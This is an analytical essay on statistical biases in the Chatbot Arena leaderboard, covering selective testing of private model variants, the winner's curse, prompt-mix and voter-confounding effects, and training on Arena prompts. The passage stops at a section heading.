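Suppose a developer submits the same model under two names. Each score is equally likely to be above or below the model's true score. The higher score is below the true score only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time. With 27 copies, the highest score is almost always above it.

Singh and colleagues prove this for any number of independent scores with the same distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one score is at most $x$. The probability that all $N$ scores are at most $x$ is $F(x)^N$, which is smaller than $F(x)$ unless $F(x)$ is 0 or 1. The expected gain from keeping the highest score is therefore positive:

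$$E[\text{highest of } N] - E[\text{one score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-F(x)^N\right)dx > 0$$

The gain depends on how noisy the scores are. Against equally strong opponents, the standard error of an Arena score after $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is the standard error times a factor that depends only on $N$. Singh and colleagues use $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for this factor, which is 2.80 for 50 variants. That formula is an upper limit and becomes accurate only for extremely large $N$. The true factor for 50 is about 2.25. The table shows the expected gain in points when all the variants are identical and each has 3,000 votes:

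| Variants tested | Expected gain | With the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 27 | 13 | 16 |
| 50 | 14 | 18 |

A gain of 13 points is enough to make the usual significance tests unreliable. Suppose the 27 copies are exactly as good as a rival whose score is already known precisely. A single copy has a 5% chance of looking significantly better than the rival in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The best of the 27 has a 75% chance of doing so.

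### Cohere's test entries

Because they couldn't see other developers' private scores, Singh and colleagues ran their own experiment in March 2025 with Aya Vision, a family of Cohere models that interpret images. They submitted two copies of the 8B model without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the 32B model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

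Arena objected that the paper left out the confidence intervals, which Arena had given the researchers. The revised paper includes them, and they extend about 20 points either side of each identical copy's score, so they overlap heavily. If they are 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart in about one test in four, so Arena is right that the gap is ordinary noise. But that noise was enough to put four competitors between the two copies, and a developer who could choose between the scores would have kept the higher one.

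The intervals of the two 32B versions also overlap, but only slightly. If the versions were equally good, a 38-point gap would occur only about 3% of the time, so one was probably better than the other, though not necessarily by 38 points.

These results also suggest that luck explains little of the gap between the two Mavericks. If 38 points cover only nine places, an expected gain of 13 points from testing 27 identical variants can't plausibly account for 30 places. Voters must have much preferred the experimental version.

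### What changed in the simulation

The first version of the paper also contained a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena criticised it in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. The simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and did not fit a Bradley-Terry model to any battles. The size of the 100-point increase therefore depended entirely on the spread of scores the researchers chose.

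Arena ran its own simulation, based on real data, in which all the variants were identical. The gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above, and it shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

In the revised paper of 12 May 2025, the researchers generated battles and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to them. They found a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, half the earlier figure. The revision's summary box still gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, which seems to be left over from the first version.

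The new simulation answers Arena's first objection but only part of the second, because the gain still depends on the assumed differences between variants. A 50-point gain from 20 tries requires the variants' measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times what luck alone produces after 3,000 votes. Most of the 50 points therefore come from real differences between the simulated variants. The scores of Cohere's two 32B versions are compatible with a spread that large, but two models are far too few to estimate it.

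### Separating luck from real improvement

An appendix to the revised paper gives a formula for variants that truly differ. Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, which add noise with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 6.3^2} \approx 21.0$$

Singh and colleagues put the expected gain at about 56 points. With the correct factor of 2.25, the best measured score is on average 47 points above the family's mean. The two sources contribute to this in proportion to their variances:

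$$\text{real gain} = 2.25 \times \frac{20^2}{21.0} \approx 43 \qquad\qquad \text{luck} = 2.25 \times \frac{6.3^2}{21.0} \approx 4$$

| Part of the gain | Identical variants | Variants that truly differ |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 0 | 43 |
| Luck | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 47 |

Luck contributes less when the variants differ in quality, because the best one then usually scores highest. Enough votes would remove the 4 points due to luck but leave a real gain of about 45 points, since a developer with perfect measurements would always find the best variant.

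Most of the dispute is over what counts as bias. When Arena wrote that the bias disappears, it was discussing luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, including the part that remains however many people vote. *Feedback on Figure 7* calls choosing a truly better variant "not a problem", because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

Arena has the better argument if the developer releases the variant that won. Users then get a model that Arena's voters really prefer to the developer's average variant by 43 points. If the developer releases a different variant, as Meta did, the published score is for a model users can't get.

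The real gain can also mislead readers when rivals can't test as many variants. Suppose developer A's variants average 1200 points and developer B's average 1220, both with a standard deviation of 20. A tests 50 variants and releases the winner, while B submits one. A's model then has an expected true score of 1243, and B's has 1220. The leaderboard correctly ranks A's model first, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that A builds better models, because B would have reached 1263 with the same testing. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the model family with the lower average ranked first.

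Even a real gain applies only to Arena's voters and their prompts. Willison (2025) worries in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a developer who tries dozens of variants will find the one that best suits those voters' taste for, say, bulleted lists. Someone with other tastes may gain nothing.

### Who was allowed to test

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena pointed to rules that LMSYS had published on 1 March 2024. The rules let developers of open and commercial models test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Arena also said that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, and that big companies submit more because they build more.

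The testing rules were therefore public, but it was less clear how many variants a developer could test. Arena did not promise to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants until it replied to the audit. The researchers found no private models from academic labs and took this as a sign that only some developers knew about the option. But some academic labs may have had no variants to test.

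Arena also noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because, according to the researchers, Cohere had never tested privately before then, and its private variants on the main leaderboard were part of the audit.

### What fresh votes remove

Votes cast after a developer has chosen a variant can't have influenced the choice, so a score based only on them contains no lucky gain. If the old votes still count, the gain shrinks gradually as new votes are added. With 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner gains 14 points by luck. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the winner's original 3,000, three fifths of the votes are still from the test and about 9 points of luck remain. It would take 27,000 new votes to reduce this to 1.4 points.

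Dropping the test votes would immediately remove the luck but make the score less precise. The standard error would be 7.8 points with 2,000 fresh votes, compared with 4.9 with all 5,000. An unbiased score seems worth this loss of precision, which shrinks as more people vote.

In April 2025, Arena planned to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Its mid-2025 policy explicitly allowed all developers to test several variants but did not include this label.

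Under Arena's current rules, any model that was tested anonymously and then released carries a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes, however many variants the developer tested. But the rules no longer specify how many votes are enough, or whether votes from the test stay in the score after the preliminary period. They also treat 1,000 votes as the minimum for a stable rating. With so few votes, picking the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would add 25 points by luck, instead of 14.

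The rules on releasing a different model from the one tested are stricter. A developer can give the public early access to a model on Arena and get a score before the official launch, but it must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Developers must also keep a launched model available for at least 30 days. Under these rules, Arena would have to remove a model like the experimental Maverick from the leaderboard.

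The rules still set no limit on the number of private variants beyond the site's capacity. Developers can withdraw variants, and neither they nor Arena has to disclose how many were tested or how those variants scored. The 30 April 2026 version of the rules was the same in these respects.

### Limits and disclosure

Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every variant's score and capping the number of private variants, for example at three at a time per developer. Choosing the best of three identical variants gains 5 points on average, compared with 13 points for the best of 27. But a developer could easily get around a limit on simultaneous tests by testing 27 variants in nine rounds of three. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommended a limit for each model launch, which would prevent this.

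Willison asked for a footnote on the leading model showing how many variants its developer had tested and what they all scored. Readers need the scores as well as the number of variants, because the effect of luck on the winner's score depends on how much the variants differ. A reader who knows only that a developer tested 50 variants can't tell whether luck added 4 points or 14.

With all 50 scores, a reader could estimate the winner's true lead over the family average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 21 points and the sampling error from the votes has a standard deviation of 6.3, about 91% of the variance reflects real differences between the models. Reducing the winner's 47-point lead by 9% gives an expected true lead of 43 points. Full disclosure would probably make some developers test fewer early models, since their failures would become public. Arena could reduce this effect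 by publishing the scores under code names after the launch, as long as it identifies the developer.

### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

Even if a developer doesn't disclose its private testing, outsiders can still work out how many hidden variants would make a published lead unconvincing. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, September 2026) presents a method for this. It tests whether any of the developer's variants is truly better than a given rival. If none is, a lead by chance is most likely when all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so that case is the hardest to rule out.

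Suppose there are $k$ variants, each score has a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of any two variants have a correlation of $\rho$. The probability that the best variant leads the rival by more than $m$ is then

$$P(\text{lead} > m) = E_G\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{m-G}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{k}\right]$$

$G$ is the luck that all the variants' leads share, including any bad luck the rival had, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once $G$ is fixed, the variants' remaining luck is independent, so raising $\Phi$ to the power $k$ gives the probability that none of them leads by more than $m$. The formula averages over the possible values of $G$. An analyst enters the published lead and finds the largest $k$ for which the formula gives a probability of at most 5%.

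The answer depends heavily on $\rho$. Variants that tend to get the same questions right share most of the chance error in their scores, so testing another one adds little. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

Outsiders can't measure the correlation for hidden variants, and even for known ones it depends on the method. For one family of small models, it was 0.90 across all the questions in two benchmarks but 0.46 for the average of the two scores. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the questions but caused 91% of the random variation in the average. When the researchers treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, rather than single questions, as the random unit, the correlation rose to 0.92. They therefore publish a curve showing the largest $k$ for each correlation.

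Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on questions with fixed answers. Even assuming no hidden testing, 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model were not statistically significant. The top model's lead was significant under that assumption. With a correlation of at least 0.56, it could remain significant if there were 17 hidden variants, but not if there were 20.

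Picking the best variant should inflate scores more on Arena than on a test where every variant answers the same prompts. Arena's private variants answer different prompts from different voters, so their sampling errors are mostly independent, and 27 variants give a developer nearly 27 independent chances at a lucky score. A model with 3,000 votes needs a lead of about 10 points over a rival whose score is known precisely to pass a one-sided 5% test. If the model is the best of 27 independent variants, it needs a lead of about 18 points.

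The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants in advance. It doesn't cover developers who use early results to design the next variants, a practice Arena encourages by sharing conversations from the tests.

### Correcting the winner's score

The model at the top of a long list is likely to have been lucky, so its score tends to be too high even when no developer hides anything. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, November 2026) gives a correction for it.

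Their method draws a random sample of $m$ tasks, with repeats, from the benchmark's $N$ tasks and ranks the models again on that sample. It then compares the new winner's score on the sample with that model's score on the full benchmark. The sample score is usually higher, and the average excess over thousands of samples shows how much luck raises a winner's score. Smaller samples are noisier, so the method multiplies the excess by $\sqrt{m/N}$ to get the correction for the full benchmark. It uses fewer than $N$ tasks per sample because otherwise it would treat tiny, accidental gaps between the models as real.

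On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowers their score by 0.9 percentage points to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. By the same method, 13 models form a leading group that can't be ranked using this benchmark.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. On average, the first-place model's score was off by 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it.

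The correction needs a table of every model's results on the same tasks, so it would have to be adapted for Arena, where each battle has its own prompt and only two models. It also covers only the models in the table, so on a public leaderboard it can't correct for variants that a developer tested and withdrew. Arena has the votes on those variants and could include them in a correction without publishing their scores.

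## Which prompts people bring

Arena's voters write the prompts and judge the answers. The share of prompts about code or poetry depends on who visits and what they need, not on a decision by the company. A model can therefore move up or down the leaderboard because visitors' prompts have changed, even if the models and the voters' tastes have stayed the same.

Model rankings differ by subject. In LMArena's *Arena Explorer*, which sorts conversations by topic, the rankings for programming differed significantly from those for creative writing and for puzzles and mathematics, two other large categories.

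### What people ask

A conference poster by Chiang and colleagues put coding at 280,000 of Arena's 1.5 million votes in mid-2024, or 19%. What seems to be the latest full breakdown appears in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* and runs to 25 July 2025:

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Conversations of several turns | 17.8% |
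| Long queries | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

The shares add up to 134% because one prompt can fall into several categories. They include only the first vote in each session, so that a person who keeps asking follow-up questions doesn't dominate (one session contained 118 votes). But Arena's scores use every vote, and about 30% of votes come later in a session, so the mix of prompts behind the scores differs somewhat from the published one. Coding's share has probably grown since then, because the battles Arena now inserts into single-model chats involve more coding.

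Prompts also vary with how people are recruited. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study that paid people in the US and UK to compare chatbots on topics they chose. Only 2.4% of the conversations sought technical assistance, while 71.5% sought information and 10.5% sought personal advice.

HUMAINE's 2.4% and Arena's 25.8% measure different things. An AI model assigned each HUMAINE conversation one main type of task, so a question about how a programming language works could count as information seeking. Arena's coding label covers any conversation that involves code. HUMAINE's classification by subject is some help, with technology at 8.1% of conversations, behind health (12.9%) and sports (8.8%). Arena's visitors almost certainly ask about code more often than the panel did, but these figures can't show by how much.

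Even Arena's own figures are hard to compare over time. The recorded share of instruction-following prompts fell in 2025, and LMArena attributes most of the fall to a new AI model that labels the prompts. In a test against reference labels, the old model had a precision of 0.566 (the share of its positive labels that were right) and a recall of 0.886 (the share of true cases it found). The new model had a precision of 0.886 and a recall of 0.698. Dividing recall by precision shows that the old model marked about 57% too many prompts as instruction following, and the new one about 21% too few. The change of model would therefore have roughly halved the recorded share even if visitors had kept asking the same questions.

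Other changes in the prompts are real. In their audit of Arena, Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Introducing the leaderboard may therefore have attracted the Chinese prompts needed to compute it. The auditors also noted that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded requests such as summarising a long contract.

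### How the mix decides the winner

Suppose a model wins 60% of its coding battles against a rival and 45% of all other battles. If a share $s$ of the prompts is about code, its overall win rate is

$$0.60\,s + 0.45\,(1-s) = 0.45 + 0.15\,s$$

| Share of coding prompts | Win rate | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 45.4% | −32 |
| 19% | 47.9% | −15 |
| 25.8% | 48.9% | −8 |
| 33.3% | 50.0% | 0 |
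| 50% | 52.5% | 17 |

The model loses with both Arena's 2024 and 2025 prompt mixes, although the growth in coding prompts has halved its deficit. It ties when a third of the prompts are about code. A software company whose staff ask about code half the time should choose this model even though it trails on the leaderboard.

To find that out, the company needs the win rate in each category and each category's share of its own work. Averaging per-group results, weighted by each group's share of the target population, is called post-stratification. It works well for large categories such as coding, but narrow ones have too few votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SQL, the standard language for querying databases, accounts for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes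 in total to get enough about SQL.

### A leaderboard for every prompt

Frick and colleagues, a Berkeley team that includes founders of Arena, get around this shortage by learning from all the votes at once how each model's score varies with the prompt. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard or P2L, keeps the Bradley-Terry model but makes every score a function of the prompt $z$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m' \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}(z)-\xi_m(z)}}$$

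To produce the scores, the researchers took an ordinary language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each ranked model. They then trained the whole network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, as in the ordinary fit. A network that ignored the prompt would output the same scores every time and reproduce the ordinary leaderboard.

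The training data contained up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 models. Frick and colleagues found almost no preference for the left or right response in these votes, and their formula has no term for position. The network takes only the prompt as input. If OpenAI's o1 has usually won on mathematics, the network learns to give o1 a high score for mathematical prompts. It can therefore rank models on a question that none of them has answered.

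Most readers want a ranking for many prompts, such as a company's chat history. P2L first predicts the win rate $p_z(m,m')$ of each pair of models on each prompt, then looks for the single list of scores that fits all these predictions best. Let $Q$ be the chosen distribution of prompts and $\ell$ the same penalty as in Arena's own fit. The combined scores $\tilde\xi$ are those that minimise

$$E_{(m,m')}\;E_{z\sim Q}\left[\ell\left(p_z(m,m'),\;\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\tilde\xi_{m'}-\tilde\xi_m}}\right)\right]$$

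The predicted win rate takes the place of a vote, as if an unlimited number of people had voted on every prompt in $Q$. The outer average is over pairs of models, so the analyst still has to decide how much weight to give each pair.

P2L gives the lead that one model would have over another if people voted on a given mix of prompts, which can differ from the average of its leads on those prompts. Suppose model A leads model B by 400 points on half the prompts and ties with it on the other half. The average of the two leads is 200 points. But A wins 90.9% of battles on the first half and 50% on the second, or 70.5% overall, which corresponds to the 151-point lead that P2L gives.

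One version of P2L also uses votes that mark both answers as bad, by imagining a useless model with a score of zero. The probability that a voter rejects both A and B is then

$$P(\text{both bad} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_A(z)}+e^{\,\xi_B(z)}}$$

Two models that each score 0 on a prompt would both be rejected a third of the time, and two that each score 2 only 6% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit treats the two cases alike because it uses only the differences between scores. A company that wants to know whether any model can handle its prompts also needs the absolute level of the scores.

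### How well it predicts votes

Frick and colleagues tested P2L on 41,507 votes held out of training. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin toss. P2L improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on the coin toss, and its lead grew with more training data and larger networks. This is good evidence that which model wins depends heavily on the prompt.

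The researchers also used P2L as a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 they entered four routers on Arena as if they were ordinary models, each choosing among 34 existing ones. All four scored higher than the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206. The top router took first place with 1389 points to Gemini's 1364, a lead that corresponds to winning about 53.6% of battles. When each system was judged by its worst category, the best router led the best single model by 51 points.

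The score of 1389 is probably a little too high. The four routers received 8,616 votes in total. If those votes were evenly divided and the routers were equally good, picking the highest score would add about 8 points by luck. The winner also came from the second-smallest network, although larger networks otherwise tended to do better, and the researchers say chance could explain this.

P2L needs few prompts to rank models for a category. For Chinese and mathematics prompts, its combined ranking came close to ordinary regression's after 100 to 250 prompts, whereas ordinary regression needs thousands of votes. A company could submit a few hundred prompts from its own records and get a ranking without asking anyone to vote.

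That ranking would still describe the tastes of Arena's voters. Frick and colleagues checked the combined rankings against other votes from the same site, which shows that P2L can reproduce Arena's category leaderboards but not that those leaderboards hold for other people. They also tested P2L on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers. The router based on the largest network scored 59.3, higher than any single model it could choose from. Learning from votes therefore helped P2L somewhat in finding correct answers, at least in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

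### Five rankings instead of one

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, suggest publishing a small "portfolio" of rankings instead of one global ranking. They analysed 89,193 Arena votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They grouped the votes by language, language family, task and combinations of these, and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to every group with at least 50 votes. Including the global ranking, they had 389 rankings from which to choose the portfolio.

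In the study, a ranking covers a vote if it gives the losing model at most a certain chance of winning. At the 35% limit the study highlights, the ranking must give the actual winner at least a 65% chance. An algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of those left over, and so on. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking alone.

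The researchers conclude that nearly all users belong to one of five "preference clusters". But at the 35% limit, the rankings that the algorithm picked came from votes on Thai prompts, Dutch prompts that call for creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian prompts that require specialist knowledge. These small groups are unlikely to represent the tastes of almost everyone on Arena.

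High coverage doesn't require real clusters. Any ranking with wide gaps between the models, paired with its exact reverse, covers every vote, because one of the two always favours the winner. This is true even if everyone votes at random. Small groups easily produce rankings with wide gaps, because 50 votes spread over 52 models reflect mostly chance. Moondra and colleagues note that, among Italian creative writing prompts, the fit put four models in order although the only votes on them compared the first with the fourth and the second with the third. They also measured coverage on the same votes they used to fit the rankings.

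Two of its other arguments are weak as well:

- About 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same two models went the other way. But this would also happen in a population without any clusters. If everybody has a 64% chance of preferring A to B, 36 votes in 100 go to B and cancel 36 of A's, which makes 72.
- The study calls the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable because a gap of 50 points means a win rate of 53%. On the scale that Arena uses, 50 points mean 57%, and enough votes can establish a difference of either size.

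Comparing different ways of dividing the votes gives the researchers better support. Rankings by language had much wider gaps than rankings from random groups of votes or from votes cast in the same hour, and chance can't explain the difference if the random groups were equally small. P2L also predicted votes outside its training data well, which is stronger evidence that preferences vary with the prompt, because a network that had only memorised chance patterns would have predicted those votes badly.

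A portfolio could still be useful if Arena named the groups in advance, for example German speakers who ask about code, and tested each ranking on fresh votes. Readers would also have to know which ranking to consult. The 96% figure depends on matching each vote to whichever ranking fits it, which nobody can do before seeing the vote.

### When the questioner is also the judge

P2L and category leaderboards can change the mix of prompts but not who judged the answers to each one. On Arena, the person who asks a question about code also judges the answers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the question from that person's taste.

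A model that wins 60% of coding battles on Arena and 45% of the rest may write better code. It may instead give terse answers, which programmers like on any subject and other people don't, and only programmers may be asking about code. Arena's records would be the same in both cases. The difference would matter to an accounting firm that employs no programmers but whose staff will use half of their prompts to ask for small scripts to process spreadsheets. The model will win 52.5% of comparisons at the firm if it writes better code, but 45% if programmers just like terse answers. Reweighting Arena's votes to match the firm's mix of prompts gives 52.5% either way.

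Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this problem with the comparison to medical treatment that Schnabel and colleagues used for film ratings. Here the treatment is the prompt $x$ together with two responses $y$ and $y'$, and the outcome is the verdict. Let $L(x;y,y')$ equal 1 if a given person would prefer $y$ on seeing all three, and 0 otherwise. An analyst would like to assume that

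$$E\big[L(x;y,y')\big] = E\big[L \mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y'\big]$$

The left side is the average verdict if the whole population judged this prompt and these responses. The right side is the average verdict of those who did. The two are equal if each person's verdict is recorded correctly, what people see is unrelated to their tastes, and there is overlap.

When people write their own prompts, what they ask can be related to which answers they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of technical terms and also like such answers more than other people do. Expertise is then a confounder, because it affects both the question and the preference. Data from Scale Labs support the claim that expertise affects the question. Experts in every profession studied asked harder questions than other users did, and when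 legal and medical professionals asked about their own fields, 50.7% and 61.2% of their prompts, respectively, counted as highly difficult.

Arena Expert, a ranking that Arena launched in November 2025, has the same ambiguity. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, it uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. A model that does better there than on the general leaderboard may be good at hard questions, or it may write in a way that experts like.

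If the site knows who the experts are, it can compare verdicts within each group. But this requires the groups to ask about the same topics, and there is no overlap on code if only programmers ask about it.

Strict overlap would require every group to judge every possible text, which is infeasible because people almost never see the same prompt and responses twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require only that each group judge every combination of the features that matter, such as topic, length and accuracy, and that the analyst can identify those features.

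Weak overlap makes reward models less accurate even without a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on pairs of responses rated for truthfulness and for following instructions, then tested them on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The models picked the preferred response 64.5% of the time when the two qualities were unrelated in the training data, but only 57.8% of the time when the correlation was 0.9, because few training pairs then showed which quality mattered more. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

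### An experiment on confounded prompts

The main experiment uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset in two parts. In one part, raters judged which of two responses was more helpful, mostly for ordinary requests. In the other, they judged which was less harmful, mostly for prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The rater's aim is therefore correlated with the type of prompt. Other researchers had added synthetic judgments for the missing combinations, such as which response to a provocative prompt is more helpful.

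With these additions, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control how often the prompt matched the rater's aim. A 100% match reproduces the original dataset, and at 50% the prompt and aim are unrelated. They trained reward models on 30,000 examples at each of six levels and gave every model the rater's aim. The simplest model received the aim as one more input. The most elaborate, called adversarial, had a second network that was trained to predict the aim from the main network's internal summary of the text. The main network was rewarded when this prediction failed, which pushed it to discard information about the type of prompt.

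The table shows how often the models picked the response that the label favoured. Guessing would give 50%.

| Match in the training data | Simple model, mismatched prompts | Adversarial model, mismatched prompts | Adversarial model, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With complete confounding, the adversarial model did little better than guessing on mismatched prompts, and slightly worse than the simple model. Adversarial training helped only when the data contained some mismatched examples. On matched prompts, accuracy rose slightly as the confounding got worse, so a developer who tested only on the kind of data that users supply would have chosen the most confounded training set.

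The problem is harder on a real site than in the experiment. The models were given each rater's aim, whereas Arena has no information about why somebody prefers an answer. The experiment also had only two aims and two types of prompt. On the other hand, users' prompts surely overlap somewhat on Arena, since programmers also ask about holidays and other people sometimes need a script.

### Giving people someone else's prompt

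Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard. A leaderboard could approach this by asking some voters to judge battles on randomly assigned prompts that other users wrote. A difference in those votes between coding and other prompts could then no longer come from a difference between the people who write each kind of prompt.

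A site would need to randomise only some of its prompts. If it assigned one prompt in five at random between two equally common types, half of those, or 10% of all prompts, would be mismatched, which corresponds to the 90% row of the table. For the adversarial model, going from 100% to 90% achieved more than half of the improvement from full randomisation. In the accounting example, the firm wants to know whether people who don't program prefer the model's code 60% or 45% of the time. About 90 votes from such people on randomly assigned coding prompts would usually be enough to tell.

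A drawback of random assignment is that people are worse at judging answers to other people's questions. The person who asked for a cover letter knows which job it is for and what she left out of the prompt, while a stranger can only judge whether it reads well. A stranger without medical training may prefer the more confident of two answers about a drug, whichever is right. Random assignment therefore works best among people who could plausibly have asked the question. For instance, a request for a spreadsheet script could go to office workers in general. Many visitors would also skip a task that doesn't help them, so a site would have to record how many do.

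Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest also collecting short explanations from raters of why they chose a response, and background data such as demographics or earlier use. Either could reveal part of why raters' tastes correlate with the questions they ask. Neither replaces random assignment, because some relevant differences between people will remain unrecorded.

### Training on Arena's prompts

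Developers can also train on the prompts they receive from Arena's visitors, and they receive more prompts when they test more private variants. Singh and colleagues reported that Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Many of these prompts are repeated. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month eliminated an average of 20% of the prompts. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word.

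To see how much such data could help, the auditors trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. The auditors then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena's users, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

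| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The auditors see this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model improves on one test without getting better in general. They call their estimate conservative because they did not try to find the best training recipe and had less Arena data than large developers do.

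Arena rejected the conclusion that such training could produce a 112% gain on its leaderboard. It pointed out that ArenaHard is a static test of 500 items, which an AI judge marks without human labels, and said the test doesn't represent Chatbot Arena.

The objection is right about the size of the gain. Nobody voted on these three models, and they may have learned what GPT-4o scores highly more than what people prefer. The auditors anticipate this objection by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's. But that figure comes from models that developers had trained in many different ways, so it doesn't guarantee that training on Arena data raises both scores equally.

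Still, at least some of the improvement probably carries over to the leaderboard, because the test uses prompts from Arena's own visitors and Arena's researchers published it as a cheap substitute for the leaderboard. The reason for the improvement is less clear. Samples from Arena battles could teach a model both which questions to expect and what popular answers look like, and the auditors did not vary the two separately.

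A live test would need few votes. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 Elo points. If the full gain held with human voters, the version with 70% Arena data would beat the version with none in about 76% of battles, and 50 votes between the two would almost certainly show a difference.

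## Who votes: open websites and the HUMAINE panel

Even if a leaderboard weights every kind of prompt correctly, its rankings can still misrepresent what chatbot users prefer, because the people who vote may have different tastes from those who don't. An analyst needs to know who the voters are to correct for this, but little information about Arena's voters is public.

### What Arena's records contain

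In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest language models, but they didn't base this on a survey. The site has grown a lot since then, and in 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users. Many of them probably have no special interest in AI, but outsiders can't tell how many of these users vote.

Each battle record holds the prompt, the two responses, the models' names and the vote, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025). The record has no field for the voter's age, education or occupation. The company may know somewhat more about voters, since Arena's *Privacy Policy* lists city, state and country among the data it may collect, and the site uses IP addresses to look for abnormal voting. But LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* from October 2025 required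 an account only for certain features, and in January 2026 LMArena still told visitors that their votes were "not connected to personally identifiable information".

More votes make Arena's leaderboard more representative only if they come from people whose tastes were missing before. Arena, however, tells visitors that the more they vote, the more "reliable and representative" the leaderboard becomes.

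### How a small correlation becomes a large error

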